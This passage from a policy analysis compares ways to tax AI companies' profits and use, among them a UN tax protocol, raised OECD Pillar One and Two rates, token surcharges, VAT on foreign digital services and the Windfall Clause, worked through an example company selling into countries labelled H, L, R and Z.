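### The dispute over opt-outs and votes

Business groups say that a tax on gross payments would harm the countries it is meant to help. They rely on an Oxford Economics study of the similar Article 12AA, which the International Chamber of Commerce commissioned. According to NFTC, the study found that developing countries would lose more revenue from weaker trade, investment and growth than they would gain from the tax. Tax Justice Network quotes José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia, calling the analysis flawed, and its own chief executive calling the report "facts-for-hire". Those replies concern who paid for the study more than the errors in its model. A better answer is that the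 predicted losses depend on companies bearing the tax and then cutting back or raising prices. Companies have little reason to do either where their home country credits the tax in full.

Supporters cite a Tax Justice Network estimate that countries could collect an extra $500 billion a year by taxing multinationals where their real economic activity takes place. The estimate assumes a complete change in how countries divide profit, so it is not a forecast of revenue from a protocol that covers only services and caps the rate.

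European governments have focused on how the protocol would affect their existing treaties. They want to choose, treaty by treaty, whether it applies, as they could under the Multilateral Instrument. According to ICTD, tax treaties cover 81% of the world's imports of services by value, so a protocol that applied only where no treaty existed would exclude most of this trade. Among low-income countries, however, treaties cover only 11%.

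India and the African Group reject opt-outs from the main rules. Countries can already decline to join the protocol, and the African tax administrators pointed out that even the Multilateral Instrument has a compulsory core. South Centre would go further and have the protocol override conflicting treaties automatically or, failing that, require countries to renegotiate them by a deadline. The current draft allows no reservations but does not yet include the rule on existing treaties.

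The dispute over treaties has turned into one about voting. In August, the official leading the talks on services said the committee would seek consensus but decide by ordinary majority if that failed. The official added that a handful of OECD countries was not a majority. Belgium's delegate replied that countries in the minority would then have no reason to contribute. Some European delegates sat out part of an afternoon session in protest. Switzerland said the draft had no majority either, since the African Group had wanted a different text.

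A majority can adopt a protocol that H dislikes, but it binds H only if H consents. This is a good answer to the objection that voting would impose taxes on unwilling countries. It also means that winning a vote may bring L little money.

European governments have mixed interests. In the example, R would collect $3 billion a year from a 5% tax on its own purchases, so a rich country without large AI companies could gain a great deal. But many European countries sell more services to most of the likely members than they buy from them. ICTD notes that the country they buy more from than they sell to is often the United States, which has left the negotiations.

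### If the AI companies' home country stays out

The protocol would apply only to companies resident in its member countries. If H refuses to join, its treaty with L stays as it is, and L still collects nothing on the parent company's direct sales.

L would do better if the company sold through a subsidiary in a member country. If the subsidiary in Z made the sales and Z joined, L would collect $500 million, and Z would give up the $150 million it would have charged on the $3 billion of profit. The company could avoid this by selling from H instead. If the seller in H kept a 2% margin and paid the rest of the profit to the subsidiary in Z as a royalty, the company would owe $42 million in H, $140 million in Z and nothing in L, which is $318 million less than if it sold from Z. The principal purpose test would be a weak defence even if H's treaty contained it, because the parent has a real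 business in H. H's tax authority might object to the royalty, but any extra tax would go to H.

Countries that have no treaty with H, by contrast, can tax payments to the AI company under their own law, at whatever rate they choose. Many countries have no income tax treaty with the United States, whose only such treaties in Africa are with Egypt, Morocco, South Africa and Tunisia. For Nigeria or Kenya, the obstacles to taxing an American AI company are collecting the tax, the risk that customers will bear the cost, and pressure from the US government. A protocol without the United States would do little about any of these, because it could not make the US credit the tax.

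The protocol could still help its members with companies from other countries. China has taken part in the talks, and if it joined, it would have to credit the tax that members charged on paid services from Chinese AI developers. In return, members would have to keep their tax on those payments below the agreed maximum, so ICTD expects countries with few treaties to hesitate before signing.

L could also end its treaty with H and then charge the 5% under its own law without waiting for anyone. But the treaty also protects L's exporters and limits the tax that H can charge on dividends, interest and royalties paid to people in L. Without the treaty, the company would also have no right to a credit in H, so it would have more reason to pass the tax on to its customers.

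## A proposal to raise both pillars for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes keeping the two pillars and raising their percentages, whereas the UN protocol would add a new taxing right alongside them. Market countries would share up to 50% of a company's residual profit, rather than 25%, and the minimum tax rate would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%. Both would increase gradually as AI changed the economy. Each government would still decide how to tax companies too small for the international rules.

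The proposal doesn't say how profitable a company must be before the higher rates apply. Pillar Two covers any group with at least €750 million of revenue, including supermarkets and steelmakers with thin margins. If negotiators raised its rate and kept that threshold, they would be taxing companies based on size rather than profitability. A group's tax bill would also jump when it crossed the threshold. In a country with a 21% rate, a group with $100 million of profit would owe $4 million more a year. The Windfall Trust expects governments to add intermediate rates to make the increase more gradual.

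### Wages, profits and superstar firms

In OECD countries, income tax and social insurance contributions average 34.9% of what an employer spends on a worker, while the average tax rate on company profit is 20.2%. If a firm replaces a worker who cost it $100,000 with AI that costs almost nothing, and keeps the saving as profit, the government's revenue falls from $34,900 to $20,200, at least until shareholders receive dividends or sell their shares.

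The Windfall Trust also expects profit to concentrate in perhaps two to ten dominant companies per industry, because leading models are expensive to train but cheap to deploy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise expect labour's share of income to fall, and think most of the gains from growth may go to a narrow group of people and firms. The tax on these profits would also be concentrated in a few countries. Google already pays more than 80% of its company tax in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue.

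The last premise is that governments can tax these profits heavily without much damage. Fox and Liscow (2020), in *A Case for Higher Corporate Tax Rates*, argue that the US corporate tax falls increasingly on economic rent, and that a higher rate would therefore do little harm to economic activity.

However, the rent may arrive later than the job losses. In the model from *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI rents are too small early in the transition for a profit tax alone to compensate displaced workers, so the government must also tax workers whose skills AI makes more valuable. OpenAI's current losses are consistent with that early stage.

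### Which change reaches L

If market countries share 50% of residual profit, L's tax base from the example company doubles to $1 billion and its revenue doubles to $250 million. L would collect twice that from a 5% tax on gross payments, and three times that if countries divided all the profit by sales.

The Windfall Trust says this change would not affect the total amount of tax, but that is true only if the country giving up the profit taxes it at the same rate as the country receiving it. If Z provides the relief for L's tax, Z gives up $50 million at its 5% rate, and the company pays the remaining $200 million of L's tax.

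A 25% minimum raises far more money, but almost none of it reaches L. Leaving aside the exclusion for payroll and assets, the top-up tax is 20 percentage points on the $20 billion of profit in Z, or $4 billion, and four points on the $40 billion in H, or $1.6 billion. The total is $5.6 billion, compared with $2 billion at the present minimum. Z and H can each collect the tax on the profit in their own country first. Even with the small support office described earlier, L would collect only about $14 million, and only if neither Z nor H collected any of the tax.

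Only the larger share of residual profit does much to spread the gains among countries, because the higher minimum tax mostly brings more money to governments that can already tax the company.

Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about the minimum tax in *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, and would put a stronger Pillar Two ahead of other reforms. They point out that a high minimum rate would stop companies from shifting profit out of large markets such as India. But that would help only countries where a multinational has a taxable business, and the example company has none in L.

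Even a local subsidiary might leave L little to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the UK, finds that the ordinary company tax captures almost none of the rent from AI, because the rent leaves the country as a deductible licence fee. Pillar One avoids this problem by starting from the group's worldwide profit.

A minimum tax could also share the gains if its revenue were divided according to sales, though the Windfall Trust does not propose this. The EU Tax Observatory's *Collecting the Tax Deficit of Multinational Companies* considers a version in which an EU country, acting alone, collects part of the tax that foreign multinationals have underpaid. If L could do this in proportion to the companies' sales there, it would collect 5% of the $5.6 billion, or $280 million, slightly more than from the change to Pillar One.

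### The $400 billion estimate

The Windfall Trust gives a "ballpark" figure of at least $400 billion a year in extra revenue from a 25% minimum, but shows no calculation. It cites OECD data on multinationals' effective rates and reasons that the new minimum would apply in most countries because their effective rates are between 15% and 25%. This reasoning explains why revenue would rise faster than the rate. In the example, the minimum rises by two-thirds but the top-up tax almost triples, because H's profit is now taxed below the minimum too.

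Alstadsæter and colleagues provide an actual estimate, for a tax without the exclusion for payroll and assets. The last column assumes that the countries where companies report their profit collect the tax. If home countries collected it, poorer countries would receive even less.

| Minimum rate | Worldwide revenue per year | Part from American companies | Part collected by low- and lower-middle-income countries |
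| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | $270 billion | $97 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 20% | $475 billion | $146 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 25% | $713 billion | $202 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 30% | $984 billion | $262 billion | $11.5 billion |

Raising the minimum tax rate from 15% to 25% adds $443 billion, so $400 billion is about right for a minimum tax with no exemptions. Raising the existing tax could add less than that. American companies account for $105 billion of the increase, and excluding them leaves $338 billion, although top-up taxes in havens would recover some of the difference.

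The same model predicted $220 billion from a 15% minimum with the first-year exclusion. The OECD's estimate for 2024, based on company accounts, was $90 billion to $124 billion. Part of the gap is because many countries had not yet adopted the tax. If the predicted increase shrank in the same proportion, it would be roughly $180 billion to $250 billion.

The data also leave a lot of room for error. In its 2021 estimates, the EU Tax Observatory put the gain from moving to 25% at €383 billion using 2016 figures and €545 billion using 2017 figures. More countries reported for 2017, but some of the recorded profit was probably dividends that companies had counted twice.

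How the money would be divided is clearer than how much there would be. At 25%, the 64 low- and lower-middle-income countries in the table would collect about 1% of it. Those figures leave out the benefit of reduced profit shifting, but that benefit would have to be enormous to raise their share much.

### An 80% rate, and companies that split up

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made a more radical proposal in 2020, though only for the United States. Corporate tax rates would rise in steps to 80% on annual profit above $10 billion (Avi-Yonah, 2021, *A New Corporate Tax*). His main aim is to limit the power of very large companies, which he argues was also the purpose of the original US corporate tax of 1909.

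If H adopted his schedule, the example company would owe H $40 billion on its profit above $10 billion and at least $2.1 billion on the rest, while L would collect nothing. The company could not lower this tax by reporting profit in Z, because his proposal would include foreign subsidiaries in the American tax return.

The company could save up to $29.5 billion a year by splitting into six companies that each earned $10 billion. Avi-Yonah calls this "a feature of the proposal and not a bug". The owners would have to give up control rather than just create six subsidiaries, because he would add together the profits of companies linked by 50% ownership, measured by votes or value.

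Splitting is less welcome to a government that wants revenue. The Windfall Trust concedes that a progressive tax would give companies a strong incentive to split, and says only that careful design could mitigate most such problems. The existing thresholds already help, because the example company would have to split into roughly ten separate groups to escape Pillar One and more than 200 to escape Pillar Two. If all market countries charged L's 25% rate and Z provided the relief, the 50% version of Pillar One would cost the company about $2 billion a year, which is a weak reason to break up a business earning $60 billion.

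*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* recognises that if a split produced real competition, L's government would have less rent to tax. A split might also produce no competition, because if a company separated its chips, models and apps, each new company could still dominate its own market.

### Investment and the measurement of rent

To protect investment, Avi-Yonah proposes letting companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. At a 50% tax rate, a company that buys a $100 million machine immediately saves $50 million in tax, and the government later takes half of what the machine earns. The government has in effect paid for half the machine, so an investment that was worth making without the tax is still worth making with it. This works only if the company has enough other profit to use the deduction and the tax rate stays the same.

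The Tax Foundation's *Business Tax Base Can't Justify an 80 Percent Business Tax Rate* accepts that combining immediate deductions with an end to interest deductions would distort investment less, but argues that this doesn't justify an 80% rate.

Risk is a good reason to reject that step for AI. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of ten AI companies. Nine fail, and the tenth takes in $150 billion above its running costs in one year. The investors have made $50 billion overall, but the tenth company is taxed on a profit of $140 billion. Avi-Yonah's top rate would take at least $106 billion and leave the investors with less than half of their original $100 billion. A 25% tax would take $35 billion and leave them $15 billion ahead. Much of the successful company's apparent rent was the return investors needed to accept the risk. Refunding part of the failed companies' losses would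 reduce the problem, but neither proposal offers this.

His treatment of research would be especially hard on AI developers. He thinks research produces rents, so he would have companies deduct its cost over 15 years. Suppose a new developer has $30 billion of revenue, $10 billion of running costs and $30 billion of training costs. It loses $10 billion in cash, but if training counts as research, it deducts only $2 billion of its training costs in the first year and owes tax on an $18 billion profit.

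Profit in dollars is also a poor measure of rent, because a retailer can earn $10 billion just by being very large. Avi-Yonah, however, thinks all the companies that earned more than that in 2019, which he says included Home Depot and Pepsi, had some monopoly power. Pillar One's residual profit is a better measure, since a retailer with $10 billion of profit on $200 billion of sales has none.

The 25% minimum would still tax part of the return that investors need. If they need 10% on $100 billion of data centers, the long-run exclusion exempts $5 billion of profit and leaves the other $5 billion subject to the minimum, although none of it is rent. In a country with a 15% tax rate, the top-up would be $500 million a year. Alstadsæter and colleagues would abolish the exclusion because it lets countries use very low rates to attract factories. Doing so would double the top-up in this example.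 Their revenue estimates assume that the exclusion is gone, so a government that claims the tax falls only on rent can't count on all of that revenue.

### The prospects for a deal

Governments could not bring Pillar One into force at 25%, and they exempted American companies from much of Pillar Two at 15%. The Windfall Trust replies that its proposal is a long-term strategy, and that crises make governments more willing to try new ideas, such as sending money directly to citizens during the Covid pandemic. A crisis could just as easily make H's government keep the money for its own displaced workers, who can vote there.

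The higher minimum has better prospects because the United States could want it for its own reasons. *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (Clausing, 2026) proposes raising the American rate to 29.7% for companies with more than $50 million of income and taxing their foreign profit at about 25%, country by country. If H were the United States, it would collect about $4 billion on the example company's profit in Z. The full plan would raise about $4 trillion over ten years.

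Clausing would then seek new talks on Pillar Two, but suggests an international minimum tax rate of only 18% or 20%. She thinks Pillar One is unlikely to return and that a fresh start on taxing rights may be more sensible. Raising Pillar One would therefore help L more than raising Pillar Two, but is less likely to happen.

Combining the two changes could make both easier to accept. With a 25% minimum, the company would save nothing by reporting profit in Z. If it moved all $60 billion to H, and H raised its rate to 25%, H's revenue would rise from $8.4 billion to $15 billion. H could then give up $2.5 billion to relieve the tax that other countries charged on their $10 billion share, and still collect $4.1 billion more than it does now.

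But H could raise its own rates and keep the $2.5 billion as well, so it would need something in return for sharing, such as other countries' help in stopping companies from moving their headquarters abroad.

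## Taxes on AI use, collected in the customer's country

L can tax what its own residents buy without H's consent. A tax on purchases depends on where the customer is, so it applies wherever the seller has its headquarters, servers and software rights. It also applies to unprofitable companies, which still include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

### A surcharge on tokens

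A token is the unit of text a language model processes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell access to a model through its programming interface bill customers for the tokens in each request and answer. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on that bill. If a customer uses $1 worth of tokens and the rate is 10%, the AI company would owe ten cents to the government of the country where the customer is. Companies with little revenue would be exempt.

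The surcharge would apply only to final consumption. A student in L who uses a chatbot for homework would trigger the tax, but a law firm that uses one to draft contracts would not. Irwin and colleagues exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment in AI. Taxing it would also raise the prices of whatever businesses make with AI.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), would tax AI use for a different purpose, to create jobs in the United States. It would charge AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). If H passed such a law and it covered worldwide sales, H would collect $6 billion a year from the example company, including $300 million on sales to customers in L. L would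 receive none of this money and would have to charge its own tax to get revenue from AI use.

### Three ways to check the count

Irwin and colleagues worry that an AI company would report fewer tokens to the tax authority than it bills to customers, since only the company can see everything its model does to produce an answer. They therefore propose requiring cloud providers, whose machines run the models, to check the count in up to three stages.

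The cloud provider can act as an outside check by logging the tokens that its customers' models process, which the tax authority compares with what the AI company reported. Cloud providers already record how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of work, but tokens are harder to verify. A company can divide the same text into tokens in several ways, answer with a cheaper model than the one it bills for, or generate long hidden reasoning. Statistical marks in the text and sealed areas of a chip that record what a model did could help, but neither yet gives a reliable count. The check is also not independent when one company owns both the model and the data center, as Google does.

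If the outside check fails, the authority charges a standard amount based on average use. If a model's answers average 1,000 tokens and the company reports 400, the company would pay tax on 1,000. Norway taxes oil in a similar way, using a standard price instead of the one a company reports. Nobody has yet worked out how to calculate these averages for every model and language and keep them current, and the authority would still need to know which model produced the answer. Irwin and colleagues suggest using data from AI companies such as Anthropic and Perplexity, but this would give those companies some influence over their own tax bills.

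The last resort is an inspection by auditors with access to the model's internal workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, this is the only stage that could work. AI companies would resist it because it could expose their most valuable trade secrets. L accounts for 5% of the example company's sales, so L has little power to insist on an inspection.

However, a percentage tax does not need most of these checks. A 10% surcharge depends on how much the customer pays, which banks and card companies also record. The number of tokens matters only if the tax is a fixed amount per token, which would be a poor design anyway. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports the commentator Dave Friedman's objection that token prices have been falling about two-hundredfold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, but 2,000% when they cost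 five cents. A fixed amount would also be unfair to speakers of some languages. If a model needs twice as many tokens for a sentence in L's main language as in English, speakers of that language would pay twice the tax.

Ordinary consumers also rarely pay per token. They usually pay a monthly subscription or nothing. L would have to tax the subscription price, so in practice the token tax would be a sales tax on AI services, and it would collect nothing on a free chatbot.

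### Value-added tax from foreign sellers

Many countries already collect such a tax through their value-added tax (VAT). Each business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases, so the price the final consumer pays includes the whole tax.

Older VAT laws often missed imported services because they treated a service as supplied where the supplier performed it, so a film streamed from abroad went untaxed while a local one was taxed. Modern laws generally use the customer's location, as Hebous and colleagues explain. A business customer reports the tax itself and, if its own sales are taxable, deducts the same amount straight away. For sales to individuals, the foreign seller must register with the tax authority in the customer's country, add VAT to its price and pay the tax to that authority. More than 60 countries have adopted this method for online services and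 cheap imported goods. In 2025 more governments extended these duties to foreign suppliers and online platforms, according to the OECD.

VAT also settles the case of the tutoring app, which Pillar One and the UN draft leave unclear. The firm in H that runs the app buys the model as a business input and sells the app to students in L. L taxes the full price of the app, which includes whatever the firm paid for the model.

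Indonesia has collected VAT on digital services since July 2020. Its tax office designates the companies that must charge the tax. By the end of April 2026, it had designated 264 companies, and the 232 that had met their obligations had paid about $2.24 billion in total, according to VietnamPlus' *Indonesia removes OpenAI from VAT collection list for digital services*. Annual revenue rose from 3.9 trillion rupiah in 2021 to 8.44 trillion in 2024 (about $470 million at the April 2026 exchange rate), according to an earlier VietnamPlus report.

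AI companies are part of this system. ANTARA reported that Indonesia appointed OpenAI as a collector, but the country removed it from the list in April 2026. The tax office called the removal an administrative adjustment and gave no further reason. It added Perplexity the same month, and in May it designated Kling AI and PLAUD, according to Zatnika (2026), in *DGT Appoints Two AI Companies as VAT Collectors for Electronic Commerce*.

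The European Union has schemes that let a company register in one member state and declare its VAT for all of them there, as the European Commission's *Continued growth in revenue and registrations confirms success* (2025) describes. Companies declared €38.8 billion in VAT through these schemes in 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Most of that did not come from foreign digital companies, because the total includes VAT on physical goods and on sales by European businesses. In 2024, when the total was about €33 billion, the scheme for sellers based outside the EU brought in €2.8 billion, according to the European Commission. That figure probably leaves out some American AI companies, since OpenAI, for example, sells to Europeans partly through an Irish company.

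Hebous and colleagues estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services could raise up to 7.7% of total tax revenue in low-income countries, 3.4% in emerging economies and around 12% in rich countries. These upper limits assume that companies deliver online every service they could, and much of the money would come from domestic suppliers.

L could instead charge a customs duty on imported AI. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but the agreement lapsed at the end of March 2026. No country has introduced such a duty so far. Digital tariffs could raise no more than 0.33% of government revenue, according to one set of estimates. Hebous and colleagues prefer VAT because it can raise at least as much from the same purchases, treats foreign and local sellers alike, and doesn't burden business inputs.

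### Consumption or computing power

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, explain why a government should tax what people buy before it taxes the computers that run AI. They consider an economy where AI does more and more of the work but people still do most of the consuming. If wages fall from 60% to 10% of national income, the revenue from a 35% wage tax falls from 21% to 3.5% of national income. Revenue from a consumption tax falls less because people pay it whether their money comes from wages, dividends or government transfers.

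A steady consumption tax also doesn't discourage saving. Suppose the rate is 25% and someone has $125, enough to buy $100 of goods today. If they invest the money for a year at 8%, they have $135 and can buy $108 of goods. They can buy 8% more by waiting, just as they could without the tax. A 25% tax on investment income would reduce that gain to 6%.

A tax on computing power is a tax on equipment, so companies would build less computing capacity. The tax would also accumulate along supply chains. If a brewery uses AI to plan production and a trucking firm uses AI to deliver the beer, the price of the beer includes the tax twice. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore apply token taxes only to final purchases, through existing VAT or sales taxes.

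They make some exceptions, including a tax on a chipmaker's monopoly profit, since that is economic rent. A tax on AI used in production can also push developers towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, although this stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Taxes on computing power would become much more important later if AI systems began to use a large share of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption, because a tax on what people buy would miss that activity.

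A simpler reason for L not to tax computing power is that the example company has no servers there. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) also warns that taxes on data centers' electricity or water could lead companies to move their computing abroad.

Irwin and colleagues give another argument against taxing computing power. If a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half as many calculations, a tax on calculations raises half as much, although the answer is just as useful. They say a token tax would still raise the same amount. That is true of a fixed amount per token, but not necessarily of the percentage surcharge they propose. If the developer passes on the saving by halving its price, a 10% surcharge also raises half as much.

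Korinek and Lockwood's argument supports an ordinary VAT on AI more clearly than an extra tax. They see little benefit in taxing some goods more heavily than others in today's economy, although they expect different rates to become more useful as wages decline. A special rate would also force officials to define an AI service. For example, if word-processing software included an AI assistant at no extra charge, L would have to decide how much of the price to tax at the special rate. A single rate for all services would avoid this problem.

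### Who pays the $400 million

If final consumers make 40% of L's $10 billion of purchases from the example company, a 10% tax on that $4 billion of sales would raise $400 million a year, more than three times what L would collect from Amount A. But L's own consumers may pay much of the tax, depending on whether the company adds it to its price or lowers its price to offset it.

| What the company does | Change in price to consumers | Tax collected by L | Paid by L's consumers | Paid by the company |
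| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds the whole tax to its price | +10% | $400 million | $400 million | none |
| Absorbs about half | +5% | $382 million | $200 million | $182 million |
| Absorbs the whole tax | none | $364 million | none | $364 million |

These figures assume that people buy as much as before. In the first case, the tax moves income within L and brings in none of the company's profit from abroad. It may still be worthwhile, because the government could spend the money on people who have lost their jobs to AI.

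The available evidence suggests that consumers and business users pay a good part of such taxes. Hebous and colleagues find that countries that introduced taxes on digital companies' revenue later imported fewer digital services, as would be expected if the companies had raised their prices. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that e-book publishers would keep much of a VAT cut as profit. By the same logic, a company with a high margin might absorb part of a VAT increase, but an AI developer with a thin margin has less room to do so. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that higher prices could shut out people who can barely afford AI.

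They also claim that a token tax would reduce inequality between countries. It would, compared with a tax that only H can collect, but the effect is modest. If every country charged 10% and consumers made 40% of purchases in each, H would collect $4 billion, R $2.4 billion and L $400 million.

### Profit from business customers

Exempting businesses makes sense for a government that wants to tax its own economy efficiently, but less so for one that wants a share of a foreign company's profit, because much of that profit may come from business customers. In the example, the exemption leaves $6 billion of L's purchases untaxed.

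*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* models a country like the UK that imports its AI, following 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and foreign owners over 600 periods. Robots take over routine work and AI takes over skilled office work. Competition pushes down the return on robots and computers, which anyone can buy, but the AI model belongs to a foreign company that charges businesses a licence fee well above its costs. The fee comes to about 13% of national output, a figure chosen to represent a mature industry dominated by a few companies rather than today's industry.

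The simulation then compares taxes by how much revenue they raise once the economy has automated, and by how much of the country's capital foreigners end up owning.

| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign-owned share of capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company tax only | almost none | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withheld from the licence fee and paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

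The robot tax is easy to collect, but it does not apply to the licence fee, where the lasting profit is. The taxes on AI revenue and on the fee itself do. In the model, foreign ownership grows because the AI company uses its fees to buy local businesses. If it took the money out of the country instead, foreign ownership would fall, but the country would have less capital and its output would be about a quarter lower.

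A tax that reaches the AI company's profit can also reduce national output if the company responds by offering less of its technology. In a version of the model with this response, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level as the tax on AI revenue rises from zero to 40%. Tax revenue keeps rising with the rate, but is 5% to 25% lower than if the company had not responded. The model caps how much output the tax can destroy in each period, so its results do not rule out that a very high rate would raise less than a moderate one. The size of the loss is illustrative, but a loss near a fifth of output could easily outweigh the tax revenue.

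The company can also reduce its tax by booking the licence fee in a low-tax country. In the simulation, making this easier cuts revenue from the combined taxes from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. Moving the servers makes no difference, because the tax depends on where customers use the AI.

The simulation doesn't directly test a VAT that exempts business purchases. But the fee that carries the profit in the model is a business purchase, so the token tax would not apply to it. An ordinary VAT would tax it only indirectly, when consumers bought the finished products. To tax the fee directly, L would need something closer to the withholding taxes in the UN protocol. Extending the 10% tax to business customers would raise another $600 million, but L's own businesses would pay whatever part of it the company didn't absorb.

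### Private hardware and foreign accounts

Some AI use involves no sale. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, all Chinese companies, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Someone in L who does this receives no bill, and no cloud provider can report the use. Irwin and colleagues regard this as a core problem for a token tax. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips and into devices on the chips that would report how their owners use them, though that much surveillance would be hard to justify for a 10% surcharge.

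The exemption for businesses narrows the gap. A company in L that runs an open-weight model for its own work avoids no token tax by doing so, because it would owe none if it bought the same service from the example company. If it uses the model to sell a chatbot to the public, L can tax those sales like any others. The use that escapes the tax is mostly by households, and by organisations such as banks and schools that often can't deduct VAT on their purchases. They would still pay VAT on the computers they use to run the models.

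Under the American bill, by contrast, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut its workforce costs, according to the office of Rep. Casar, one of the bill's sponsors. This covers business use, but officials would have to establish why a company's wage bill had fallen.

Free models could reduce tax revenue more by lowering prices than by hiding use. If competition from free models halved the example company's prices, and L's consumers bought the same amount, the 10% tax would raise $200 million instead of $400 million. Consumers would save $2 billion before tax, so L as a whole would be much better off.

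People in L could also avoid the tax by opening accounts with foreign addresses. On a $20 subscription they would save only $2 a month, and the seller can compare the address with the country of the customer's card and internet connection. Large organisations could save more. A bank's head office abroad could buy AI services for all its branches, and the branch in L would use them without recording a purchase. Hebous and colleagues recommend that VAT laws cover such transfers within a single company.

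### What a treaty would add

L could charge VAT on imported AI under its own law, because income tax treaties don't prevent this. A treaty would mainly make collection easier. A developer with customers in 100 countries may have to register in each one, and a small developer may not do so. Lower-income countries could copy the EU's system, in which a seller registers once and the member states pass the tax on to one another. They could also agree on how to determine where a customer is, so that no sale is taxed twice or missed. If they wanted to inspect a model's internal workings, a joint audit would carry more weight than a request from L alone.

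An additional tax aimed at AI companies would need more protection, since the United States has threatened tariffs over taxes on its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues propose that willing countries act together, and note that the EU enacted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But the EU is a much larger market than a group of countries like L, which would have much less influence.

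L would be in a stronger position if R joined, because together they account for 35% of the example company's sales. R could gain $2.4 billion a year from the tax, but it could collect that under its own law, so it would have little reason to join L unless it also expected retaliation and did not want to face it alone.

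## International funds fed by AI profits

Under a tax treaty, the country with the right to tax an item of income usually keeps what it collects. Pillar One would work the same way, with each market country receiving the tax on its own share of the profit. One exception is customs duties in the EU, where member states keep a quarter of the revenue they collect and pass the rest to the EU budget. No similar worldwide arrangement exists for company profits.

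Pooling the money means that a country can benefit regardless of where a company does business. L could receive a payment even if nobody there bought anything from the example company. Contributions to the fund would depend only on the company's worldwide profit, so nobody would have to trace its sales. However, L would depend on whoever pays into the fund and whoever divides it.

### The Windfall Clause

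*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) sets out the best-known plan for pooling AI profits. AI companies would legally commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The plan does not need governments. In a talk with the same title, O'Keefe put such profits at more than 1% of world output, or trillions of dollars a year.

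Their sample schedule works like income tax brackets, except that the thresholds are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The middle column applies it to today's world output of roughly $120 trillion.

| Company's annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Part of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
| --- | --- | --- |
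| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | none |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The example company earns half of the first threshold, so it would owe nothing. If Nvidia repeated its October 2026 quarter for a whole year, it would earn about $261 billion and owe $1.4 billion, or about 0.5% of that. A company would have to earn about $1.5 trillion a year to owe 5% of its profit under the schedule.

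The Clause is attractive mainly because a company that commits early can promise a great deal at little expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (all figures are in 2010 dollars). It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion that year, or almost 10% of its profit.

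In 2019, however, those payments were four decades away and would probably never come due. The paper assumes a 1% chance that the company reaches such profits, and that the payments then continue forever. If they were certain, the payments would be worth $65 billion in 2019, discounted at about 10% a year, which is roughly the cost of capital for an internet software firm. At a 1% chance, the expected cost is $649 million. A rate of exactly 10% would put the expected cost nearer $1 billion, so the paper seems to have used a slightly higher rate. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $414 million that year.

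By the same arithmetic, the promise quickly becomes expensive. If the payments were ten years away and the chance of owing them had risen to 10%, the expected cost would be about $190 billion. A board might approve $649 million as philanthropy, but it is hard to imagine one approving $190 billion. It may already be too late for the leading AI companies to make the promise cheaply.

American company law would probably permit the Clause. Directors must act in the company's interest, but courts give them a lot of latitude over donations and judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, a year when the company was valued at only $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, which would have been excessive pay for the head of so small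 a company, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them. Dennis and colleagues are less confident, because the cost to a company that actually owed hundreds of billions might outweigh any benefit to its reputation.

A bigger weakness is that the schedule applies to each company separately, so the Clause would raise far more from a single dominant company than from several large firms with the same combined profit. If AI profits reached $6 trillion a year and one company earned all of them, that company would give away about $970 billion. If ten companies earned $600 billion each, they would give away $48 billion in total.

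O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. They argue for the Clause because it requires persuading a few companies instead of a political majority, and because the money can cross borders, which tax revenue rarely does. A company could also write its promise so that it would owe less if governments later taxed the same profit heavily. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the Clause as a middle way for when ordinary taxes cannot cope with monopoly profits.

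They are right to worry more about evasion. If the promise covered only the parent company's own profit, the example company could keep $20 billion of its $60 billion out of the calculation by leaving it in Z. The contract would need to define group profit as carefully as Pillar One does, and someone would need standing to sue.

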